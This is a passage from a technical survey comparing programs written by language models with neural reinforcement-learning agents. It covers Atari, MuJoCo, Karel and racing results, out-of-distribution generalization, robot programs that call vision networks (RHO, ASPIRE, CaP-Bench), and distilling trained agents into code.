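| Garnier and colleagues, fluid flow | Same number | Ordinary sensors | Best program against best network |
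| Weng, 57 Atari games | Same number at each comparison | Images or game memory | Median over games |
| Ahmed and colleagues, six Atari games | Under 60,000 on most games, against 100,000 or 20 million for PPO | Lists of objects with velocities | Best episode in a run, median of three runs |
| Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 19 tasks | Fewer for programs on 14 tasks | Usual observations, with an explanation of each variable | Average of three runs |

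The Car Racing experiment comes closest to a fair test, although its main result started from a seed program. Access to internal game state mattered less than one might expect, since Weng's programs did better from images than from game memory. An object list is a bigger advantage because the program doesn't have to find the objects in an image.

### Counting steps, tokens and lucky games

Ahmed and colleagues report that their Pong program took 7 model calls and 25,312 environment steps. That count stops at the best program, but the run continued to 20 episodes, and the later ones were needed to show that no better program would follow. If the later episodes were about as long as the earlier ones, the full run took around 70,000 steps. The strongest PPO agent used far more, at 20 million steps. It scored higher than the programs on Pong, Breakout and Freeway and lower on Space Invaders,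 Asterix and Fishing Derby.

Scoring each method by its best episode makes those results harder to interpret. If 20 programs were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, the best of 20 games would lie about 1.9 standard deviations above the true average. PPO plays far more games, so the rule may inflate its score even more. Replaying each finished agent on fresh episodes would remove this bias.

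How much time is saved by using fewer steps depends on how fast the environment runs. On Flappy Bird, Ahmed and colleagues used 21,419 steps, 20 model calls and 96,000 tokens, while PPO needed 2 million steps to play comparably well. In a simulator that runs 10,000 steps per second, 2 million steps take just over three minutes, and the model calls could easily take longer. On a robot that takes 20 steps per second, 2 million steps would take about 28 hours.

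Token use can also grow while training time shrinks. *ENPIRE* (2026), a study of coding agents that improve policies on real robots, found that larger teams of agents succeeded sooner but used disproportionately more tokens, with a sharp rise between four and eight agents. Reporting only hours or environment steps would hide this increase.

### When a prompted model can replace reinforcement learning

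Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill use PromptPO, the method from the opening section in which Gemini 3 Pro writes and revises programs, to test when a language model can replace algorithms such as PPO and SAC. On each task, they compare PromptPO with the best of one or more neural methods.

| Tasks | PromptPO against the best neural agent | What the programs do |
|---|---|---|
| Five random grid worlds | Level on all five, though neither solved two of them | Plan a route at every step |
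| Point Maze (rolling a ball to a goal) | Level, with about a seventh of the steps | Steer in proportion to the error |
| Four Meta-World tasks for a robot arm | Better on one and level on three, with fewer steps | Steer in proportion to the error |
| Six MuJoCo tasks for simulated bodies | Worse on four, no worse on two | Steer in proportion to the error |
| Simulated insulin dosing, pandemic rules and highway merging | Better on insulin and traffic, level on the pandemic with under a sixtieth of the steps | Follow handcrafted-looking rules |

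Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill report that code policies matched or beat reinforcement learning on 15 of 19 tasks. That total includes two grid worlds where both methods failed, so 13 is a better count of the tasks where the program was competitive and useful.

The grid worlds are the most informative part because the researchers generated them at random. The agent loses a point per step and gains 1,000 at the goal. Some squares may hold it in place, some may send it back to the start, and others end the game with a penalty of 1,000. The program receives a number for each square but no explanation of what the numbers mean. On three boards, PromptPO produced its best program in the first round. These are the planning programs that learn from earlier play, so much of the learning apparently happens inside the program and not through the language model's revisions.

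On the other two boards, reaching the goal earns a reward only if the agent has visited two special squares in the right order. Neither PromptPO nor the neural agents discovered this rule by trial and error within the budget. When the researchers added text about the two squares and the flags that track visits to them, PromptPO found a nearly optimal policy. PPO has no obvious way to use such an explanation. PromptPO also receives the reward function as source code, so the language model can read what earns points, while a neural agent has to infer it from experience.

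Actions that are easy to describe in words also helped. Meta-World programs command the displacement of the robot's gripper, so a useful rule is just

movement = k · (target position − gripper position)

In MuJoCo, a program must set a torque for each joint. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suggest that language models are bad at this kind of fine control. They expect similar trouble when the reward is a neural network that the language model can't read.

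Other results point to a narrower weakness, which is choosing the numbers. Ahmed and colleagues split the work on ten MuJoCo tasks. The language model writes a list of features φ, such as a joint's speed or a sine wave that sets a walking rhythm, and random search fits a matrix W of weights:

action = clip(W · φ(observation, time))

On nine of the ten tasks, these controllers beat programs that plan with a model-written simulator. On six, they also beat a planner that had the true simulator. In exchange, they are somewhat harder to read. With 20 features and eight joints, W would hold 160 fitted numbers, and a reader could understand each feature but might not see what the sum does. Weng's walking robot and Garnier and colleagues' flow controllers also show that code can handle smooth control when an agent has a planner or enough trials for tuning.

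The neural baselines in the PromptPO study were fairly strong. According to *When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, a longer web version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) tried 81 combinations of PPO settings on every grid world, with three runs of each. They left QR-DQN, another neural method, at its default settings to save computation. Anyone tuning PPO this way would need 243 runs per grid world, and adding those to the step count would make PromptPO look much more efficient. PromptPO has fewer settings, but they also affect its results. Generating five programs per round instead of ten lowered its final scores, and generating 20 used more environment steps.

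Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their comparison "intentionally asymmetric" because the neural agents start from random weights. The comparison is reasonable for choosing between the methods, but it can't show that Python is a better form for a policy than a neural network, because only the Python policies drew on Gemini's training.

### What the model remembers about the test

Some of that knowledge is about the benchmark itself. The standard Point Maze map appears in the online documentation, and Gemini reproduced it from memory, without internet access. Solving that maze would therefore have been partly recall, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill drew a new map for the reported experiment and searched the other programs for similar copying.

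*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models' code for simulating the game CartPole contained constants from public implementations, although its logic was different. But public solutions don't always lead to high scores. On ordinary programming problems, the models in that study failed every problem from one website whose solutions were online and did best on problems from the only site without online solutions.

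Researchers can check for this kind of leakage, called contamination, in several ways. Liu and colleagues looked at GPT-4's release date and whether good Karel programs were available online, questioned the model directly, and added two new Karel tasks. GPT-4's first drafts also made the search more efficient on the new tasks, so memorized solutions cannot explain the whole benefit. Recent models' high success rates in Huang and Xiao's unpublished dungeon game are stronger evidence that memorization is not the whole explanation.

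Testing on new levels doesn't control for general knowledge. Gemini had never seen the random grid worlds, but it certainly knew standard planning algorithms. A practitioner would count that knowledge as skill, though it still confounds a comparison of code and neural weights as forms of policy. One way to remove the confound would be to train a network to imitate the finished program and then test both on new levels. Both would start with the same strategy, so any remaining difference would be better evidence about the effect of the policy's form.

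### Do programs generalize better?

Before language models wrote policies, the main performance argument for code was that programs handle situations unlike those in training, called out-of-distribution (OOD) situations, better than neural ones do. This is plausible because a short program has little room to store incidental details of its training levels, and a loop that moves the agent until it meets a wall works on a grid of any size.

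Most of the evidence came from three benchmarks: the TORCS racing tracks of Verma and colleagues, the enlarged Karel grids of Trivedi and colleagues, and a parking task from Inala and colleagues (2020). *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) added evidence from a second racing method, whose tree-shaped variant generalized better than the network but worse than the program.

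Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues retested all three benchmarks in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argued that most of the gap came from how earlier researchers had trained the networks. The figures below are from the study's 2025 version, by Rajabpour and colleagues.

For racing, they changed one number in the reward:

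reward = β · v cos θ − |v sin θ| − v · |d|

Here v is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the center line. When the car points along the track, the reward simplifies to v · (β − |d|), so going faster increases the reward only while the car is within β units of the center line. Lowering β from the original 1 to 0.5 halves that distance, so the network learns to drive more carefully.

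Most of the cautious drivers that could finish their training track also finished unseen ones. On Aalborg, the harder training track, they were faster than the program, averaging 2:24 per lap compared with its 2:38, though slower than the original network's 1:49. The programs' remaining advantage is reliability. Only 4 of 15 training runs on Aalborg produced a driver that could finish a lap, while all three program searches produced one that could also finish unseen tracks.

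For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues made the network's input as sparse as the program's. The earlier network received the whole grid and could learn patterns that held only on small grids. The new one receives only Karel's sensor readings and its own last action, which it needs because the sensors can give the same readings going up a staircase as going down. The researchers also replaced a more complex network that had memory with a plain one that has a single small hidden layer. Each cell below gives the return on the small training grid and then on a 100×100 grid.

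| Task | LEAPS program | Earlier PPO, whole grid | New PPO, sensors and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

This is convincing evidence that the earlier networks failed because of their inputs and training, but weaker evidence that networks are better than programs, because the new PPO agent was tuned with a sweep over 216 settings, while the LEAPS scores come from the original paper. Hill climbing on syntax trees had also already beaten LEAPS on small grids.

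Programs and networks both did poorly on the parking test, where the agent has to get out of a tighter space between two cars than it did in training. Programs solved 26 percent of training starts and 16 percent of test starts, while networks solved 86 percent and 18 percent. Two of the 30 programs solved every test start and none of the 15 networks did, but this difference could easily be chance. If each network also had a 1-in-15 chance of solving every test start, there would still be about a 36 percent chance that none of the 15 did.

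*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* replaces the general claim with two conditions. A kind of policy can generalize on a task if some policy of that kind generalizes (expressivity) and the search can find it (discoverability). In racing and Karel, networks could represent a policy that generalizes, but training with the original rewards and inputs didn't find one. Researchers can't use the conditions to predict which method will do better on a new task, but they can use them to diagnose a failure. For example, if a network can be trained to copy the general solution, expressivity was not the problem.

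Rajabpour and colleagues proposed SparseMaze as a task where networks would fail, either because they couldn't represent a good policy or because training wouldn't find one. Its corridors are wide, so following a wall doesn't work. After 21 rounds, FunSearch with the language model Qwen 2.5-Coder found breadth-first search, which explores outward from the start and keeps a queue of squares to visit. This program scored 1.00 on both 20×20 and 100×100 mazes, while a PPO network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11.

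That comparison breaks the study's own rule about inputs. The FunSearch prompt includes instructions for reading the full map of walls and the goal's position, and the resulting program uses both, while the network senses only the squares next to it. A program limited to the network's sensors could not run the same search over the map. There was also only one FunSearch run, against 30 for PPO. The result still shows that a language model readily finds a known algorithm that applies to mazes of any size. It is unknown whether a network with the map would fail.

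Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the old racing programs generalized because the search was too weak to fit them closely to the training track. Language models and coding agents optimize much better, so their programs may overfit as neural networks do. ShinkaEvolve's capture-the-flag programs, for example, overfit to their training opponents.

Code has a clearer advantage when people can repair it after a change. Ahmed and colleagues tested their three Flappy Bird programs under eight changes to the game's physics and layout. Without modification, all three survived the full 20,000 steps with stronger gravity, added drag, a mid-game rise in gravity and narrower gaps. A program failed in five other cases, and refitting only its constants restored full survival in three of them, with no further model calls. Refitting could not fix failure under reversed gravity, which requires a different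 program. The comparison with PPO covers only the unmodified game, so it's unclear how a neural network would have performed under these changes.

### Language models against earlier program search

Neurally guided program synthesis, in which a network is trained to guide the search for programs, is the natural alternative to language models. Karel is almost the only domain where the two have been compared directly. With the same limit on program evaluations for every method, Liu and colleagues' LLM-GS outperformed the neurally guided methods LEAPS and HPRL on almost every task. InnateCoder also outperformed HPRL on the harsher version of Karel.

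Part of that lead doesn't come from the language model, since plain hill climbing had already beaten both on the hard tasks. The gap between LLM-GS and hill climbing, which was large on DoorKey, is therefore a better measure of GPT-4's contribution. That comparison is still uneven, because GPT-4 received an English description of the task and hill climbing received only returns. The count of program evaluations also leaves out the compute used to pretrain GPT-4 and to train LEAPS's latent space.

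There is little evidence outside these Karel tasks. Liu and colleagues' two new tasks and their experiments in Minigrid, another grid world, compare LLM-GS only with hill climbing. Gumin and colleagues point out that earlier program search concentrated on grid worlds, and in their own continuous games they compare a coding agent with exhaustive search and PPO. The obvious missing experiment is in TORCS, where Verma and colleagues' programs needed a handwritten sketch and a neural driver to copy. A current coding agent with the same sensors and number of laps might need neither.

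### Results by kind of task

| Kind of task | How programs compare with neural agents | Evidence | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple geometry | Often level, with far fewer environment steps | Ahmed and colleagues' programs beat PPO at 100,000 steps on all six Atari games and at 20 million on three | Programs received object lists, and scores are best episodes |
| Smooth control | Mixed | PromptPO lost on four of six MuJoCo tasks; Garnier and colleagues' programs won 8 of 13 flow tasks and lost three | Good results need numerical tuning, many trials or a planner |
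| Sparse reward | Better when a description reveals the steps toward the reward | PromptPO solved a two-stage grid world only after an explanation; PPO scored zero at Gumin and colleagues' dodgeball | The description is itself privileged information |
| Rich perception | Level on simple screens, little evidence beyond them | Hu and colleagues' racing programs scored 96.4 on new tracks and PPO 94.5 | The programs relied on an existing image-processing library |
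| Long horizon | Unsettled | InnateCoder's MicroRTS programs won between 36 and 73 percent of games against a neural champion | Few programs, one neural opponent and large swings between versions |

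## Programs that call neural perception and skills

Most of the programs described so far received object lists or sensor readings, or played games with screens so simple that Weng's agent could find the ball by its color. Images from a robot's camera are much harder to interpret. A can's pixel values change with the lighting and the viewing angle, and no short set of if-statements covers all the ways the can may look. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation that involves images, describes a mismatch between code, which is discrete and symbolic, and a robot's movements, which are continuous, partly random and limited by calibration and contact. Contact is hard because a gripper that is a centimeter off may push an object away, and what happens next depends on friction and balance, which the program usually can't measure.

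The usual approach is a hybrid in which the program calls a neural network to find an object or plan a grasp, then uses the result to select the next action.

### Vision written by hand

In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, Kumar (2026) let a coding agent choose its perception method, and it wrote color filters. The agent, Claude Code running a Claude Sonnet 4 model, wrote Python controllers for a simulated arm with one color-and-depth camera. After each trial, it received images from key moments, a log of the controller's steps and the current source code. It then wrote a new controller, including the low-level movements, for the next trial. The language model did not run while the arm was moving.

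In one task, the arm had to put a cola can in a bin. The first controller looked for a silver can, but the simulator drew a red one, so the arm got stuck. The second averaged the positions of all red pixels, and a small red marker in the bin pulled the average away from the can. The third used only the largest connected red patch. It succeeded, and succeeded again in all 20 repeats.

Stacking one cube on another was harder because it allows an error of only about 2 cm. The first seven versions never succeeded, since their position estimates were off by 5 to 8 cm. A controller converts a pixel to a position with

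x = (u − c_x) · d / f_x  and  y = (v − c_y) · d / f_y

where u and v are the pixel's column and row, c_x and c_y mark the image center, d is the depth and f_x and f_y are the camera's focal lengths. The controller had a minus sign in front of y, which is right for many image libraries but wrong for this simulator. A cube 3 cm above the camera's central axis would come out 3 cm below it, an error of 6 cm. Fixing the sign raised the success rate from zero to 33 percent, and further corrections to the camera geometry raised it to 70 percent. Version 20 reached 91 percent. In the remaining failures, the gripper's fingers knocked the lower cube while placing the upper one. The agent identified this cause but found no way to avoid it.

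The agent could fix its vision because the faults were in code it could read and change. But the objects were brightly colored and in a simulator, and the can filter would fail if a larger red object came into view. The method also depended heavily on which agent was used, since Codex with GPT-5.3 solved none of the three tasks.

### Handing the hard parts to neural networks

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had an early OpenAI code model translate spoken-style commands into short Python programs. For "put the blue block on the bowl with the same color", it wrote:

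```
put_first_on_second('blue block', 'blue bowl')
```

The model worked out which bowl the command meant while writing the line. The system used MDETR, a neural network that locates objects from a text description, to find the objects on a real table. An ordinary script then carried out the movement. Liang and colleagues note that CLIPort, a trained neural policy, could replace the script without changing the line of code.

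In a simulator, the programs completed 80 percent of multi-step tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects, while CLIPort, trained on 30,000 demonstrations, completed none. CLIPort did better at precise placement with familiar instructions and objects, succeeding 97 percent of the time compared with 89 percent for the programs. The programs could use only the information that the available calls could provide. For example, no detector of the time could tell whether a path was "bumpy".

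The idea of saving such programs for reuse comes from work on Minecraft. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write functions such as "craft a stone shovel", stored those that worked in a library, and retrieved the five most relevant ones for each new task. In a fresh world, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded twice and needed 36 rounds. Voyager did not need vision because its programs controlled the game through an existing software interface.

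### One instruction, line by line

Suppose the command is "put the red cube on the green cube". A simplified program with illustrative thresholds might look like this:

```
1  image, depth = camera()
2  mask, score = segment(image, "red cube")        # neural
3  if score < 0.5: use the second camera
4  start = position(mask, depth)
5  grasps = plan_grasps(mask, depth)               # neural
6  grasp = best-scoring grasp the arm can reach
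7  move to grasp, close gripper, lift
8  if height("red cube") < start.height + 0.05:    # neural
       return to line 1
9  goal = locate("green cube")                     # neural
10 move above goal, lower, open gripper
```

Line 2 sends the image to a segmentation network such as SAM 3, which marks the red cube's pixels and gives a confidence score. A reader can see from line 3 that the program would switch cameras at a score of 0.4 but not at 0.94. Line 4 converts pixels to a position using the arithmetic from Kumar's experiment.

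In line 5, a network such as Contact-GraspNet proposes positions for the gripper, each with a score. Line 6 discards those the arm can't reach, using inverse kinematics, a standard calculation of the joint angles that put the gripper in a given position. This calculation and the motion planner used in line 7 may be in a separate library, but they are ordinary algorithms that an engineer can read.

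Line 8 is more misleading because it is a simple comparison of two heights, but the current height comes from another call to the segmentation network. If the network marks the wrong object, the program may treat the cube as held when the gripper is empty.

A person can predict what this program will do if they know what its calls return, but not from the camera image alone. The more each call does, the less of the robot's behavior a reader can see in the code. If a learned skill called `pick("red cube")` replaced lines 2 to 8, the reader could no longer see how the robot chooses a grasp or checks that the grasp worked.

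### How much the supplied calls contribute

A program that calls `stack_objects()` may succeed mainly because a person wrote a good stacking function. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CaP-Bench, which measures this by testing 12 language models on seven simulated tasks with progressively less help. At the easiest level, a program gets ready-made functions and the true positions of all objects. The next level keeps the functions but replaces the true positions with real perception, so the difference in results shows how much perception errors lower performance. At the hardest level, the model gets only low-level calls and their documentation.

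The models' average success rate fell each time they were given less help. Programs that the researchers wrote and debugged themselves averaged 88.5 percent, and no model matched this on its first attempt at the hardest level. This comparison favors the researchers because they could keep revising their programs. The strongest models tested, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer current.

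Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, in which several models write and revise code while the robot is working. Models wrote worse programs when given the camera images directly than when given only printed output and error messages. They wrote better programs when a separate vision model described in words what had changed.

CaP-Agent0 averaged 68.3 percent on the seven tasks but needs up to 66 model calls per trial, which is slow for a robot. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaP-Agent0 drops to 24 percent with only one attempt and no visual feedback.

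### A repository evolved in simulation and then frozen

RHO, or Robotics Harness Optimization, moves all of this revision to before deployment. It is a form of the evolutionary loop described earlier, but each member of the population is a whole repository, with a file that chooses a routine for the task, shared functions for perception and grasping, and separate task files. It works like this:

1. Choose a parent repository from the pool and run it on a small batch of practice trials, usually two.
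2. Give a coding agent the code, the scores and a diagnosis of what happened. In up to 150 turns, the agent can edit any file, run the code in the simulator and ask a vision model what changed between two images.
3. Run the new repository on the same trials, and reject it unless its total reward is higher than the parent's.
4. Run the accepted repository on all the validation trials. Keep it in the pool while it is the best on some trial that no other member covers equally well.
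5. At the end, freeze the repository with the highest average reward.

Step 4 protects a repository that does well on one difficult task but badly on the others. The final program descended from one of a few productive branches, and a search that kept only the best repository so far could have missed that branch.

With GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, the frozen repository completed 490 of 700 CaP-Bench trials (70.0 percent), using only low-level calls and one attempt per trial. Practice had covered 10 of the 100 starting arrangements for each task. The repository solved 49 of those 70 practice trials, also 70 percent, so the results show no sign of memorization.

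Elmaaroufi and colleagues present this as a new record, but the lead over CaP-Agent0 is only 12 trials in 700, which could easily be chance. The two systems also do well on different tasks. RHO's program completed 86 percent of handovers between two arms, compared with 20 percent for CaP-Agent0, but only 54 percent of cube restacking trials, compared with 89 percent. More importantly, RHO's frozen program matched CaP-Agent0, which keeps rewriting its code. RHO first needed 200 generations of practice on the same seven tasks, which took about 79 hours and cost an estimated $2,821 in model fees.

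Most of the gain came from the repeated search. A single GPT-5.5 session with the same tools produced a program that scored 30 percent. The advantage of a multi-file repository is less certain, since a search restricted to one file reached 63.9 percent and each setup was run only once.

No language model writes or changes code during these trials, but neural networks still run, including SAM 3, Contact-GraspNet and Molmo, which points to objects that the program names. Molmo is a vision-language model, so the program does use a language model, but no language model controls it.

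### Comparison with end-to-end robot networks

The main neural alternative is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. LIBERO-PRO tests such systems by altering familiar simulated tasks so that either the objects trade places or the instruction names a different goal. Elmaaroufi and colleagues evolved a second repository on the unaltered tasks and tested it on the altered ones. They took the other systems' results from earlier papers. The table gives success rates in percent.

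| Altered tasks | π0.5 (VLA) | CaP-Agent0 | RHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object set, objects moved | 17 | 22 | 12 |
| Object set, new instruction | 1 | 18 | 37 |
| Goal set, objects moved | 38 | 26 | 51 |
| Goal set, new instruction | 0 | 17 | 56 |
| Spatial set, objects moved | 20 | 12 | 53 |
| Spatial set, new instruction | 1 | 14 | 62 |
| Average | 12.8 | 18.2 | 45.0 |

OpenVLA, another VLA, scored zero throughout. The results for π0.5 suggest that it had memorized movements. With the objects moved, it put a wine bottle on the cabinet in 98 percent of trials but never put the bowl on the stove. A program that locates the named object each time has an advantage when objects have been moved. The comparison covers only altered scenes, so it doesn't show which approach is better in familiar ones.

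### When a language model stays in control

In RHO's third benchmark, from the robotics company Robotec, the language model GPT-5.1 stays in control of the robot. It reads the instruction and calls tools that find objects or move the arm. RHO could rewrite the model's prompt and the code inside the tools, but not the tools' names or inputs. On 21 hard test tasks, each run three times, the average score rose from 23.5 to 44.3 percent. On 21 easy ones, it rose from 68.3 to 88.9 percent.

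Some of the changes were simple corrections. The search found that the original prompt gave positive y as right, when in this benchmark it meant left. The new tool code rejects a "yellow cube" whose pixels are mostly another color, and searches for "tomato" if "tomatoes" finds nothing. In a representative run on the hard tasks, tool calls fell by 27 percent. When RHO could edit only the prompt, the score rose less, to 37.6 percent, and tool calls increased.

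This arrangement is harder to inspect than a frozen program. An engineer can read how the tool checks a cube's color, but GPT-5.1, not the code, chooses which cube to move next. *RACaP* (2026) is similar in that its functions and memory are frozen, but a model adjusts the calls as results come in.

### Learning from a log of every call

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what a coding agent can see when a program fails. It records the inputs, outputs and status of each call the program makes, with images from just before and after. Where possible, the images show what the detector marked or which grasps the planner proposed. The agent reads this log, repairs the program and runs it again. If repairs stall, an evolutionary search tries several different programs at once.

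In one household task, a robot had to pick up a radio from a table but never reached it. According to the log, the detector had found the radio, but the navigation call kept returning a planning error. The program was sending the robot to a spot within about 20 cm of the table's edge, which the planner treated as a collision. The agent left the vision code unchanged and added a routine that tries approaching from other directions.

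ASPIRE then saved the repair in a skill library. Unlike Voyager's functions, ASPIRE's skills are mostly advice: the signs of a failure, when the fix applies and sometimes a sketch of the code. Before a skill enters the library, a second agent has to reproduce its success.

With Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE averaged 14 percent success on the six kinds of altered LIBERO-PRO task when it had neither the detailed log nor the evolutionary search. Adding the log raised this to 62 percent, and adding the search as well raised it to 72 percent. This is strong evidence that locating the failing call was a large part of the difficulty. The 72 percent is not directly comparable with RHO's 45 percent, because ASPIRE practiced on the altered tasks themselves and wrote a separate program for each.

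Lu and colleagues tested ASPIRE's skill library on longer tasks with no further debugging. The average success rate was 4.7 percent with an empty library and 30.5 percent with skills from 90 earlier tasks. But on one stove task, success fell from 68 to 26 percent as the library grew from 50 tasks to 90. ASPIRE checks a skill only when adding it, so later entries can be misleading for some tasks.

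Newer models have removed most of these failures in simulation. With Claude Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99 percent success across 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks. Success at fitting a nut onto a peg, a contact-heavy task, rose from 9 percent with Opus 4.6 to 100 percent with Opus 5.5. RHO's program succeeded at that task once in 100 trials. Opus 5.5 also used contact differently. To get a book under a low shelf, it knocked the book flat and pushed it in, which worked in 68 percent of trials. Opus 4.6 never succeeded at this task.

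Evidence from real robots is more limited. Lu and colleagues gave three skills learned in simulation to an agent programming a different, two-armed robot. Success at lifting a soda can rose from 13 to 19 out of 20, and total token use fell by almost 90 percent. Success at opening and pushing a drawer rose from 0 to 11 out of 20. GPT-6 Astra also solved a Rubik's Cube with this robot in two of three attempts, but in that task the model directed the robot throughout.

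### When a clear line acts on a wrong answer

RHO's worst LIBERO-PRO result, a 12 percent success rate when items in the object set had moved, shows how a readable program can fail when a neural network it calls returns a wrong result. SAM 3 and Molmo found the moved target with a confidence of at least 0.94, but the gripper missed it. To check whether the gripper had lifted the target, the program called the segmentation network to find it again. The network marked either a different object that now stood in the target's old place or visual noise near the gripper. The program treated this as a successful lift, moved the empty gripper to the basket and opened it. False confirmations of this kind occurred in 325 of the 439 failures.

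The network's wrong answer started this chain, but its score was only about 0.02, and the program did not use the score. A reviewer could have spotted the missing threshold without knowing how the network works, and could have added it in one line of code. In most of the other failures, the program used up its 12 grasp attempts on positions tuned to the original layout, although the grasp planner was still proposing usable ones.

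A confident wrong answer from SAM 3 would be harder to deal with, because reading the program doesn't reveal why the network made the error. When Kumar's color filter picked out the bin marker, the agent could read the filter and see why. With SAM 3, an engineer can reword the request, demand a higher score, use another camera or replace the network, but these work around the error without explaining it.

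Logging has the same limit. A log can show that the detector marked the wrong object at step 40 and that every later line of code ran correctly on that wrong result, but not why the network marked those pixels or which other scenes will cause the same error. Learning this requires testing the network on many labeled images or studying its internals.

A log also doesn't establish that an answer was wrong. Someone has to check the answer against the scene, using the marked image or the simulator's true positions. The two easiest levels of CaP-Bench allow this comparison. If a program fails with real perception but succeeds with true positions, perception is the likely cause. A program on a real robot can't be switched to true positions. Even a "success" status may mean only that the arm completed the movement, with or without the object.

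Programs can guard against some perception errors. RHO's best CaP-Bench program rejects objects of implausible size and compares detections from two different networks before using them. Both checks are easy to read, but the comparison helps only if the networks make different mistakes. If both mark the same wrong object, the program will treat the detection as confirmed.

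## Turning a trained neural agent into code with a language model

When a robot program calls vision networks, those networks remain unreadable. Distillation tries to turn a whole trained agent into a simpler policy that imitates it, as Verma and colleagues did with their racing drivers in 2018. A language model could write this simpler policy as a program.

There are two reasons to turn a trained neural agent into code. The first is to replace the agent with a program that scores at least as well, even if it plays differently. The second is to explain the agent, which requires a program that reproduces the agent's behavior, including its mistakes. A high return is evidence of success only when the goal is to replace the agent.

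### Equal returns from different actions

In a hypothetical example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of an open 4×4 grid, loses one point per step and stops when it reaches the goal in the top right corner. The neural agent moves right until it reaches the wall, then up. One program moves up first, then right. Another program copies the agent everywhere except on the square just below the goal, where it moves down, so it moves back and forth between two squares until the episode ends after 100 steps.

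| Policy | Same action as the agent (of 15 squares) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Neural agent | 15 | −6 |
| Up first, then right | 6 (40%) | −6 |
| Copy with one wrong square | 14 (93%) | −100 |

*ReShap* (2026) defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the two policies choose the same action. This percentage depends on which states are compared. On the agent's own six-step route, the up-first program chooses the same action as the agent in three of the six steps.

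Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses an identity that connects the two measures. For an episode without discounting, it comes to

agent's return − program's return = sum of [Q(s, a) − V(s)] over the states s that the agent visits

Here a is the agent's action in state s. Q(s, a) is the return from taking that action once and then following the program, and V(s) is the return from following the program from s onward. The term is zero wherever the agent and the program choose the same action. It is also zero at the up-first program's three disagreements, because moving right first does not reduce the return. The other program's single disagreement accounts for all 94 lost points.

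A fidelity percentage alone is therefore weak evidence about return. Garrido-Merchán's worst-case limit on the loss in return is 2Rε / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward per step, ε is the share of disagreements and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a disagreement rate of 1 percent allows a loss of 200R, already the largest possible gap in return between any two policies. On a task with 16,944 reachable states, a limit based on the identity was typically about 13,700 times tighter.

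Low agreement can accompany good results outside toy examples too. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), two networks chose an optimal action in only 39 percent of states but still had the best possible chance of completing their task, because their errors were in states that didn't affect that chance. A policy that does almost nothing can also earn a respectable return, as the Ant scores of about 990 suggested. For this reason, *CAMEL* (2025) had experts watch videos of its controllers.

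### The distillation loop

With a language model as the programmer, distillation would go roughly like this:

1. Let the agent play, and record its observations and actions.
2. Describe the record to the language model, naming the observed quantities, and ask for a program.
3. Run the program on recorded states that the model has not seen, and list the states where its action differs from the agent's.
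4. Show the model those cases and have it revise the program.
5. Let the program play, ask the agent what it would have done in each state the program reaches, add the answers to the record and return to step 3.

Verma and colleagues' search found no working driver without the last step.

Most methods for distilling neural agents use a similar loop, but no language model writes the program. *ORCAID* (2026), for example, collects the states where its rules' actions differ from the agent's and fits the rules again. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* also relies on imitation learning. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model only to explain a decision tree that already imitates the agent.

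Garrido-Merchán's method, which also uses no language model, shows how improving a program's performance can conflict with describing the agent accurately. It copies a PPO agent into an ordered list of logical rules, then edits the rules and keeps an edit only if the return rises. On the task with 16,944 states, the final program reached the best possible return in every run. Where the agent's training had stopped early, the program outperformed the agent in all 15 runs. But each edit that corrects one of the agent's mistakes makes the program a less accurate description of the agent.

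### What language models have recovered

There is little direct evidence that language models can turn trained neural agents into code. Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) made one of the few attempts in *Synthesis and Library Learning*, using an agent that had learned to navigate mazes. They trained CodeT5, a small code model, on 50,000 random programs paired with the observations and actions each produced. CodeT5 then wrote 100 programs for each stretch of the neural agent's play, and the stretch counted as solved if any of them reproduced every action. The stretches began at five actions and grew longer each round, while the system saved recurring pieces of code as new functions. This method reproduced more and longer stretches than conventional program search.

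Each program covers only one stretch, so none is a policy for the whole maze. Matching a short stretch is also a weak test, because three possible moves allow only 243 sequences of five. The programs from conventional search matched some of the agent's actions but always checked the same position in its view. CodeT5's programs often checked the square in front of the agent. Eberhardinger and colleagues concluded that the search programs did not represent the agent's decision process, which is plausible but relies on a guess about what a sensible agent would look at. A better test would be to change one square in the network's input and see whether its action changes.

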